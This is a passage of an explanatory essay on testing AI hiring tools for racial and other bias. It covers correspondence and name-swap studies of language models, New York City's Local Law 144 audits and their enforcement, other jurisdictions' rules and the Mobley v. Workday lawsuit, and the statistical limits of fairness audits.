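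Older studies conflict as well. Keita and colleagues cite one from 2025, with about 361,000 résumés, in which a GPT model scored women higher and Black men lower. A study that only compares Black with white names could miss that. In a well-known 2024 study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found that models preferred white-associated names in 85% of tests. That figure is a share of tests, not applicants, so it doesn't show how large the preference was. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models ranked eight groups in a broadly similar order from subtle cues in anonymised résumés. Their agreement is good evidence of a shared pattern, but the gaps between the groups could still be small.

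These studies tested different models with different prompts, and which race the models favoured changed with both. The result for one model and prompt is therefore a poor guide to the result for another, and I don't think the studies support a general claim that language models favour one race in hiring.

A name can affect individual candidates' scores even when the average gap between groups is zero. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes an experiment in which models scored candidates under eight different names. When the models judged only an evaluative sentence from a summary of the résumé, no group did consistently better, but individual scores still changed with the name. If k of a candidate's eight versions pass, the share of pairs with different outcomes is k(8 − k)/28. With four passes it is 16/28, so changing the name would alter the decision 57% of the time. If the names that help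 one candidate hurt another, the group averages will be equal. Rhea and colleagues measured the same kind of instability by changing the file format instead of the name.

### Neutral because it can't judge

A model may also treat names equally because it is bad at judging résumés. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested the free versions of eight AI platforms with three invented résumés, for a finance director, a human resources manager and a fraud executive. Each résumé appeared under 18 names and with the name removed. The fast version of Grok looked almost perfectly neutral on the first two résumés, giving the same average rating with and without a name.

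Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs. For the human resources job, the fast version of ChatGPT scored the matching résumé 83 out of 100 and the other two 61 and 24. Grok scored the matching one 92 and the others 92 and 89. A third test used two résumés from service industry workers applying to be finance director. One was well written, and the other was full of nonsensical uses of finance terms, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok scored the first 15 and the second 92.

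So Grok could tell some résumés apart, but it seems to have relied on keywords. Changing the name may have made no difference because a name contains no finance terms. An employer who saw only the name test might have chosen Grok as the fairest option. Webster tested just three jobs, and these versions are now old, but the second and third tests are easy to repeat. They also check whether a tool responds to qualifications, as a good one should, while a name-swap test checks only whether it ignores the name.

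### What real employers' replies can show

The most realistic external test is to apply for real jobs. In a study published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies. The study was a much larger successor to the résumé experiment of 2004. Keita and colleagues give the gap in contact rates between Black and white names as 2.1 percentage points, while Gao and colleagues give it as 1.6 when comparing applications to the same employer.

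The study reflects everything the companies did with an application, including any software they used, so it can't isolate the software's effect. The researchers saw only whether somebody got in touch. Suppose an employer's software passes 50% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and a recruiter then contacts 50% of the white applicants who passed but only 42% of the Black ones. The contact rates are 25% and 21%. They would be the same if the software passed 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, and the recruiter contacted half of those who passed in each group. A recruiter's bias could even outweigh an opposite bias in the software.

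To separate the two stages, a researcher would need to know which applicants the software passed, and only the employer or vendor knows that. Invented applicants are also of little use for testing tools that require a live interview.

### From a public model to an employer's tool

Testing a language model directly solves that problem, because no recruiter is involved, but the model is only one part of what an employer uses. Talenteria, for example, extracts criteria from each job description and has the model score candidates against them. Some customers can connect their own OpenAI account and choose a different model, so two employers with the same product may be running different systems. The employer also sets the cut-off score and decides what happens to people below it.

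Any of these choices could change the result. When Karvonen and Marks added only a company's description of itself, models that had looked fair showed large gaps. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reports in *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes* that the employers it spoke to used automated tools mainly for jobs with many applicants and for graduates with little experience. A study that averages over thousands of ordinary vacancies may be a poor guide to those cases.

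An outsider can get closer to how employers use a tool by signing up as a customer and testing the real software, as Schellmann, Rhea and colleagues, and Privacy International all did. But the tester still has to supply the job, the settings and the applicants. Outsiders lack the chance to submit test applicants to the system exactly as an employer has set it up and see the score.

With that access, an audit could examine individual rejections. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes changing each applicant's traits, such as race, sex and age, to those of the favoured group and scoring the application again. A person would then review any rejection that becomes a pass. The method requires only the ability to query the employer's system, not access to its code. Barach tested it on census income records and the COMPAS data, neither of which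 contains hiring decisions.

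## What happens when a law prescribes the audit?

Outsiders can test a hiring product, but rarely with an employer's own settings and applicants. New York City tried to address this with Local Law 144, which required employers to hire an auditor and publish the results. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

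### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that helps an employer screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software qualifies only if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. This means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way.

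Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer. The first bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on experience and 30% on a written test. The score is the largest factor, so the law applies. The second gives the score and the written test 40% each and experience 20%. The score is now tied with the test, so the law doesn't apply, even though the score counts for 40% at both employers.

The agency's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also exempts software that searches a résumé database or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a particular job. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for ensuring an audit takes place, though the vendor can commission one and share it with its clients.

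### What the auditor calculates

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build or distribute the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve or license auditors.

If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it only gives scores, there may be no pass or fail to count, so the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample:

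impact ratio = group's scoring rate / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

The auditor makes these comparisons for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, which gives 23 ratios. Including the combinations improves on the pymetrics audit, whose contract left them out. The comparisons do not cover age or disability.

The median is an odd cutoff, because few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them come from the first group, the impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33, which the published audit would not show.

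The employer must post a summary on its website that gives each group's size, rate and ratio. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The law sets no pass mark. According to the agency's guidance, it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". A poor result does not oblige an employer to stop using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

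The law demands little of an audit's results, as the rule's own example shows. An invented tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". About 64% of Hispanic applicants score above the median, compared with 50% of Black applicants and 37.5% of white applicants. The impact ratios are 0.78 for Black applicants and 0.58 for white applicants, both below four-fifths. A z-test gives about 1.1 for the first gap, which could easily be chance, and about 2.2 for the second, which probably isn't. The rule doesn't require a significance test, so readers would have to run one themselves.

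### Whose data the auditor uses

An audit normally uses records of real applicants, which can come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The pool can combine applicants for different kinds of jobs. As the pymetrics records showed, this can hide disparities in individual jobs. An employer that contributes records of 200 applicants to a pool of 200,000, or 0.1% of the data, can post the result as its own audit.

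Pooling helps small employers, which may never have enough applicants for a meaningful test. When there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data. The agency has not defined "statistically significant" or set any standards for test data, but it forbids auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, for example with software that infers them.

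### Searching for the audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits from 391 employers. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a determined job seeker might. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so low-wage employers were probably under-represented. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings, then found two more audits by emailing the employers.

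| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers that posted nothing had broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool at all, or might have decided that its tool carried too little weight to count. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Others might have been waiting for an auditor, sent their notices by email, been unaware of the law, or had an audit done and kept it private. All of these cases look the same from outside, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but not those that were required to.

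Job applicants face the same difficulty. The agency's guidance asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which are hard to provide for someone complaining that nobody told them about the tool.

In the audits that employers published, only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been mostly fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason not to post them. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though nobody outside the company knows why.

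The penalties make this behaviour plausible. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published table of low ratios would help the plaintiffs, so the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish.

### What 116 audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports by 11 auditors, from only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and all of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

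That looks very different from nine ratios in 386, but much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, so if 2.3% of all ratios were low and scattered at random, about 42% of full audits would still contain at least one. Headlines saying "most ratios pass" and "half of audits fail" could therefore describe much the same data.

The reports often left out information needed to judge a particular employer. The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some results for HireVue's tools. The law may well allow this, since employers can pool their data, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell how much of the audit concerns JetBlue.

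Test data caused worse problems, though only 16% of reports used it. Some audits used invented applicants whose scores came from a random-number function. Random scores will give every group nearly equal rates if there are enough applicants, whatever the real tool does.

The most common weakness was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, some people's race or sex was unknown, and in several these people outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must lie between

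s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

At both limits, everyone in the unknown category belongs to the group, but they were all rejected at the lower limit and all selected at the upper limit.

Suppose the tool selected 90 of a group's 200 known applicants, or 45%, and the most selected group's rate is 50%. The impact ratio is 0.90. Suppose also that the race of 50 other applicants is unknown. If all 50 belong to the group and none were selected, the group's true rate is 90/250, or 36%, and the ratio falls to 0.72. If all 50 belong to the group and were selected, the rate is 140/250, or 56%, and the ratio rises to 1.12.

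By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same racial mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures are worst cases and don't estimate how many tools fail.

A small change to the law would narrow the range. Auditors already have to report how many people are of unknown race, and the law could also require them to report how many of those people the tool selected. In the example, if the tool selected 25 of the 50, then at most 25 rejected people can be missing from the group. The group's selection rate can't be lower than 90/225, or 40%, and the ratio can't be lower than 0.80.

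### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcing the law. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department had no special knowledge of artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. It had not received many complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

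In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The agency had checked what 32 companies had posted and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

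The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The 17 are potential breaches of the audit and disclosure rules, not findings of discrimination. The comparison still reflects badly on the agency, because checking whether a posted summary contains the required items is the easiest part of enforcing this law. The agency accepted most of the recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

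The agency has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a bigger budget, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. It is less clear that the agency has become more aggressive in enforcing Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote in 2025, and in August 2026 Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement as quiet. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the city council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

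### Other ways to require testing

Few places have copied New York's formula. The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk". Most of the duties fall on the system's maker, which must manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must monitor the system in use and tell applicants about it. But the maker generally assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor, and the Act does not require anyone to publish impact ratios. The duties for hiring systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

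The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. LinkedIn is one of these platforms. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks its services create, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to set out what it will do about the auditor's recommendations, and it must later publish both the audit report and its response. An auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

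This goes further than New York's law, because the auditor has to reach a conclusion and the company has to respond to it. But two auditors can measure compliance with a broad duty, such as reducing risks to users' rights, in quite different ways, so their opinions are harder to compare than two impact ratios.

California uses the threat of lawsuits to encourage bias testing. Its rules, which took effect in October 2025, don't require employers to test their software for bias. But if an applicant sues for discrimination, the court can consider whether the employer tested the software, how well and how recently, and what it did about the results. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) says compliance is becoming more complex for employers.

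Connecticut's new law takes a similar approach. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, it requires employers to tell applicants about automated tools from October 2027, does not require an audit, and lets courts consider evidence of bias testing. Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026, and also requires notice.

This approach gives an employer a reason to run a test that suits its own jobs and cut-off scores, instead of the cheapest one that satisfies a formula. But the public may never see the results, and an employer that expects bad results may prefer not to test.

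### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can also produce evidence that no audit law requires. Many large employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

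Workday was not the employer, so Mobley first had to show that he could sue it. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court accepted a claim that Workday acted as its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Local Law 144, by contrast, places its duties on employers, not on vendors.

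In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other people with the same complaint can join. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) reports that Mobley could now notify other applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's system had allegedly not recommended. Workday suggested there might be hundreds of millions of them. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to People of Color in Tech (2026). Workday says the case has no merit and the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence".

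The court also ordered Workday to hand over a list of the customers that use its AI hiring tools. Flanagan (2026), in *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself*, takes this as a sign that the court expects liability to spread beyond Workday. A simpler explanation is that Mobley's lawyers need the list to find the applicants they are allowed to notify.

In June 2026 Lin largely rejected another attempt by Workday to have claims dismissed, as Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, describes. The next month she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

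The court did not find in any of these rulings that Workday's software discriminates. As Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks only whether it would amount to a valid claim. Mobley's rejections are weak evidence on their own, because he can't see how other applicants fared.

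But the case has reached discovery, when each side can demand relevant records from the other. Mobley's lawyers could seek the scores and outcomes of millions of applicants. They would still have to decide whether to analyze all the applicants together or separate them, for example by job. Lin treated the applicants as alike because they all allegedly faced the same discriminatory recommendations. If Workday's tools work differently from job to job, as pymetrics' models did, a single figure for all applicants could be misleading.

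The public might not learn the answer either. Parties often keep the records they exchange confidential, and if the case settles, there may never be a published finding.

### Do these audits give false assurance?

A fixed metric makes audits easier to compare and check. The auditors of HireVue and pymetrics asked such different questions that nobody could use their reports to compare the two products. New York's formula let Gerchick and colleagues combine the work of 11 auditors in one dataset. It also gave the Comptroller something definite to check, whereas under a duty to be "fair", the agency and employers would have argued about what the word meant.

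Auditors applied the formula in different ways. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the denominator is the rate for the most selected group, but 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1 because auditors disagreed about which groups to count when choosing the denominator.

The greater danger is that people read the result as answering a broader question. When the law took effect, one news headline said that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version of the audit gave no group sizes. Another auditor said that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

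An audit under Local Law 144 can support a claim such as "across the employers that supplied data, Black applicants scored above the median 0.9 times as often as the highest-scoring group". It can't support the claim that a tool is free of bias, or that it picks good employees. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under civil rights law, the question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. A tool that scored people at random would do well on New York's test but fail that one, because its scores would have nothing to do with the job.

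Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could add a pass mark. That would make the results matter more, even when they are due to chance. In another of the rule's invented examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79; selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The law lets auditors leave out the ratio for groups this small, but then the smallest groups get the least protection. In the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous people. A pass mark would therefore need a significance test and some way of combining several years' data for small groups.

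Other repairs are simpler. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register each audit with the agency before using a tool, in a public archive that keeps old versions. They also want auditors to measure disparities at the cut-offs employers use. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. With registration and this wider scope, a missing audit would be much stronger evidence of a breach, because an employer could no longer avoid the law by describing its hiring process differently.

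## Which properties can an audit verify, and how surely?

An audit can fail because the auditor chose a property that doesn't capture the harm. For example, random scores do well under New York's law. An audit can also fail because the evidence is too weak to show whether the system has the property. More data can help with the second problem but not the first.

### Does the measure capture the harm?

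Social scientists use the word "construct" for something they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, and have to infer from things they can. Construct validity is how well a measure tracks the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms researchers have found in algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its measure. COMPAS used arrests as a measure of crime, and the hospital software used the cost of care as a measure of the need for it.

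Another example is software that many US school districts use to rate teachers by the change in their pupils' test scores. A respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the score was unreliable. Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents, which suggests that the score measured something other than good teaching.

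Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and treat it as a matter of degree. Three of the seven are especially useful to an auditor:

- Content validity: the measure covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. Arrest records fail this test because they include false arrests and leave out crimes that police never solve.
- Convergent validity: the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. This check can mislead. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other risk tools, but if the other tools also rely on arrests, they share the same fault.
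- Predictive validity: the measure predicts other things that it ought to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues used this check on the hospital software when they compared its scores with patients' illnesses.

A larger sample doesn't make a measure more valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, distinguishes random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic ones, which make it invalid. Random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, but systematic errors don't. On dating websites, for example, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so by more. A researcher who averaged a million profiles would get a very precise but inflated estimate of the height gap between the sexes.

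Fairness is a construct, and people disagree about what it means. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over fairness formulas, such as the one about COMPAS, are really disputes about values, so better statistics won't settle them. An auditor can at least state which meaning of fairness the audit measures. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) recommends doing this before writing any rules for scoring a model's output. Auditors can easily reverse these steps, because a ready-made benchmark produces a number even if nobody has decided what it should mean.

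### Treating similar people alike

Most of the measures in published audits compare groups. Individual fairness, an idea that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, instead requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, use a version that applies to one person at a time. A model is fair to a person x* within a distance ε if, for every possible person x,

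d(x, x*) ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x*)

Here f is the model's decision and d measures how different two people are. The guarantee is stronger when the condition holds for a larger ε.

Suppose a tool passes everyone who scores at least 60 on a test, and d is the difference between two people's test scores. An applicant with 75 has an ε of 15, because anyone within 15 points also passes, while an applicant with 61 has an ε of only 1. Any tool with a cut-off will treat some very similar people differently, so an auditor can't demand a large ε for every applicant.

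The harder problem is choosing d. Suppose two applicants each have eight years' experience, but one took a two-year break to look after a child. If d ignores the break, they are alike and the tool should treat them alike. If d counts the break as a large difference, the tool can reject only one of them without violating the definition. Yadav and colleagues suggest that an expert in the field could supply d. But *A Report on the TCS Visioning Workshop 2020* (Chawla, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) points out that who should count as similar depends on the task, and an expert's choice may decide the result of the audit before it starts.

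A correspondence study avoids most of this difficulty, because almost everyone agrees that a name shouldn't affect the decision. But because it varies only the name, it can't test whether a tool is fair to people who differ in other ways, as real applicants do.

### Counterexamples and rates

One counterexample refutes a claim that a system never does something, but sampling can't prove such a claim, even if many tests find no counterexample.

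An auditor who finds no failures can still put a limit on how common they are. If a system fails on 1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean tests are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But a company that processes a million applications would still have almost 10,000 failures at a rate just under 1%.

That calculation assumes that the 300 inputs are a random sample of those the system will receive. Every estimated rate needs a defined population. The rates for Twitter's cropper, for example, applied to the researchers' own images, not to the pictures people posted. Chawla and colleagues consider this the hard part of auditing in theory too. Computer scientists have good methods for checking that a powerful but untrusted party has done a calculation correctly, but fairness depends on how a system treats a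 whole distribution of people.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a tool passes 50% of one group and 40% of another. The impact ratio is 0.80 however many people the auditor tested. With 50 people in each group, the overall pass rate is 0.45, so the z-test gives

z = 0.10 / √[0.45 × 0.55 × (1/50 + 1/50)] ≈ 1.0

which could easily be chance. With 200 people in each group, z is about 2.0, just past the usual 1.96 threshold. Four times as many people halve the typical size of a chance difference, so z doubles.

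The range of plausible gaps is often more informative than z. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points in favour of the second group to 29 points in favour of the first. With 200 in each group, it runs from just above zero to about 20 points in favour of the first.

Even 200 people per group would be too few for someone planning this audit. If the true pass rates are 50% and 40%, the observed gap will, by chance, fall below the significance threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the auditor needs about 390 people in each group.

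When the data are inconclusive, the result depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare a statistical test's starting assumption to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. With 50 people per group, a critic can't show that the tool treats the groups differently, but the company can't show that the gap is under 10 points either. A small sample helps whichever side doesn't have to prove its case, so presuming that a tool is fair gives its owner a reason to keep the data scarce.

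For very small groups, no result may be convincing. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how extreme a group's results must be before an auditor can call them significant:

| Share of everyone the system rejects | Smallest result that shows a group is worse off |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 rejections in a group of 10 |
| 40% | 8 rejections in a group of 10 |
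| 50% | 9 rejections in a group of 10 |
| 90% | 35 rejections in a group of 35 |

The last row matters for hiring, where an employer may reject nine applicants out of ten. If 30 members of a minority apply and the tool rejects them all, the test can't distinguish discrimination from chance. An auditor could combine several years' data if the tool hasn't changed. For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues recommend a different statistical method that gives a reliable range for the gap, though it will still be wide.

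### Why subgroups multiply

*Gender Shades* showed that auditors who compare single traits can miss a disparity that affects only a combination of them. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call such a disparity fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intended it.

The obvious remedy, checking every combination of traits, means checking a great many groups. For each yes-or-no trait, a group can include only people with the trait, only people without it, or both. With d traits, that gives 3^d − 1 groups, not counting the one that includes everybody. Two traits give 8 groups, three give 26 and ten give 59,048.

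The data also run thin. Ten traits divide people into 1,024 types, so 10,000 applicants would average about ten of each type.

An auditor also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable group. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect system is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. They therefore limit the search to groups defined by a simple rule on protected traits. They also multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so that tiny groups with noisy results don't dominate.

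That weighting can hide a severe disparity when the group affected is small. Suppose a group makes up 1% of applicants and its acceptance rate is 30 percentage points below the average. Its weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.003. A group that makes up half of applicants and is only 2 percentage points below the average has a weighted gap of 0.01. An audit that used this measure with a limit of 0.005 would flag only the second group. Ferrara and colleagues quote other researchers who object that the measure may not adequately protect small groups.

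### Is there a fast way to check them all?

Kearns and colleagues also asked whether a computer can find an unfairly treated group without checking every group. They proved that this is essentially the same problem as predicting a tool's decisions from protected traits alone. If the rule "women over 50" predicts the tool's rejections better than guessing does, the tool must be treating women over 50 differently from other people. Conversely, if the tool treats some sizeable group very differently, membership of that group helps to predict its decisions.

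Computer scientists already knew that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can solve this kind of prediction problem for every dataset in polynomial time (roughly, without the running time exploding as the number of traits grows). The same limit therefore applies to auditing, even for groups defined by simple combinations of traits.

This result concerns the worst case. With ten traits, a computer can check all 59,048 groups. With many more, ordinary learning methods often work well on real data, despite the lack of a guarantee. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search a dataset on crime in US communities with 18 protected attributes, and found that standard training methods produced models that were unfair to subgroups. Anyone with the data can confirm an unfairly treated group once a search finds it, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

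### Searching many groups without false alarms

If a system treats 26 separate groups identically and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents one method that flags groups a system treats badly and another that certifies groups it treats acceptably. Both need only a set of the system's past predictions and the true outcomes, not the model itself.

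The flagging method limits the expected share of flags that are false, as the Benjamini–Hochberg correction did in the pymetrics study. Cherian and Candès tried it on the COMPAS data, with 6,781 people and 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average, and held the expected share of false flags to 10%. If an audit like this flagged 20 groups, on average at most about two of those flags would be wrong.

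Certification needs a stricter standard, because wrongly declaring a system fair does more damage than raising a false alarm. Cherian and Candès calculate a margin of error for each group so that all the margins hold at once with, say, 95% confidence. They draw thousands of new samples from the original data, with repeats allowed, and measure how far each group's result moves from its original value. In each sample, they record only the largest movement across groups, after adjusting for the larger movements expected in small groups. They base the margins on the value that this largest movement stays below in 95% of the samples.

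Both guarantees hold only for large samples and cover only the property the auditor chose. In the COMPAS example, that property depends on arrests, not crimes.

Newer work refines these methods. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also limits false flags, but makes fewer assumptions about how the data are distributed. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports simulations in which its test missed fewer real violations than a standard t-test, especially when the data were skewed. Developers who try to correct disparities also have to separate real gaps from chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) finds that common methods for training a fair model waste effort on gaps between small groups that are only noise. Its own method penalises only the part of a gap that chance can't explain, but it has been tested on at most a few hundred subgroups.

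### What happens when the auditor gets poor data

All these calculations assume that the data is accurate, but companies often shrink, edit or disguise data before sharing it, partly to protect people's privacy. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) uses simulated audits to measure how much these changes damage an audit.

The researchers built two models to audit. One predicted which of 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years. The other predicted which of about 222,000 people on low incomes in New York State had public health insurance. They compared Black and white people in the parole case, and white people with Black or Native American people in the insurance case. Both models showed fairly small racial disparities, so the researchers also made a version of each with a large disparity by changing people's race labels in the data.

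For each of these four cases they carried out a full audit on the 30% of records that they had not used for training. They then repeated it with worse data, at three levels of access:

- The auditor receives only totals for each group, such as how many people the model wrongly labelled as future reoffenders. A Dutch human rights body used this kind of data to investigate the tax authority's childcare fraud algorithm.
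- The auditor receives individual records and the model's predictions, as ProPublica did for COMPAS.
- The auditor receives individual records but no predictions. Knowing what type of model the organisation used, the auditor trains a copy and audits that. A French campaign group, La Quadrature du Net, did something similar with a welfare fraud algorithm in 2023.

Totals gave the most reliable results. The researchers protected them with differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide whether a particular person is in the data. A number called ε (unrelated to the ε of individual fairness) controls the amount of noise, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. With the noise used in the study, each count is off by 1/ε people on average, which is 2 people when ε is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05. An error of 20 hardly matters in a count of 3,000 but can make a count of 50 unusable. With more than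 5,000 people, the auditor could still reach the right conclusion at an ε of 0.05, but with 1,000 people the auditor needed an ε of about 0.5.

Individual records were more fragile. The table gives the share of estimates that fell within the full audit's 95% confidence interval, as a range across the four cases.

| What happened to the data | Auditor has the model's predictions | Auditor trains a copy |
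|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of the records shared | 64–72% | 65–70% |
| Only 3% of the records shared | 18–24% | 19–26% |
| One variable removed | 12–93% | Under 1% to 66% |
| 1% of values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95% | Under 1% to 65% |
| 5% of values missing for the disadvantaged group | Under 1% to 73% | Under 1% to 71% |
| Synthetic records instead of real ones | Under 1% to 7% | Under 1% to 8% |

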